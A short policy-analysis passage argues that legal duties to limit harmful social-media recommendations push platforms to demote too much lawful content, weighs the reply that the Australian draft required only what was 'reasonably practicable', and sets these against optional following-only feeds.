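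Legal duties to limit harmful recommendations give companies an incentive to demote too much. A company that recommends too many harmful posts risks an enormous fine, whereas one that demotes harmless posts risks only annoying some users. To be safe, it might demote everything about eating disorders, including advice from people who have recovered. Supporters of these duties can reply that companies already decide which lawful posts get an audience, and that the Australian draft required only what was "reasonably practicable". How much lawful speech disappears from feeds will depend on how regulators and courts apply such terms, and outsiders will need access to data to measure it. Letting people choose to see only the accounts they follow is much less of a problem, because it removes nobody's posts from the service.
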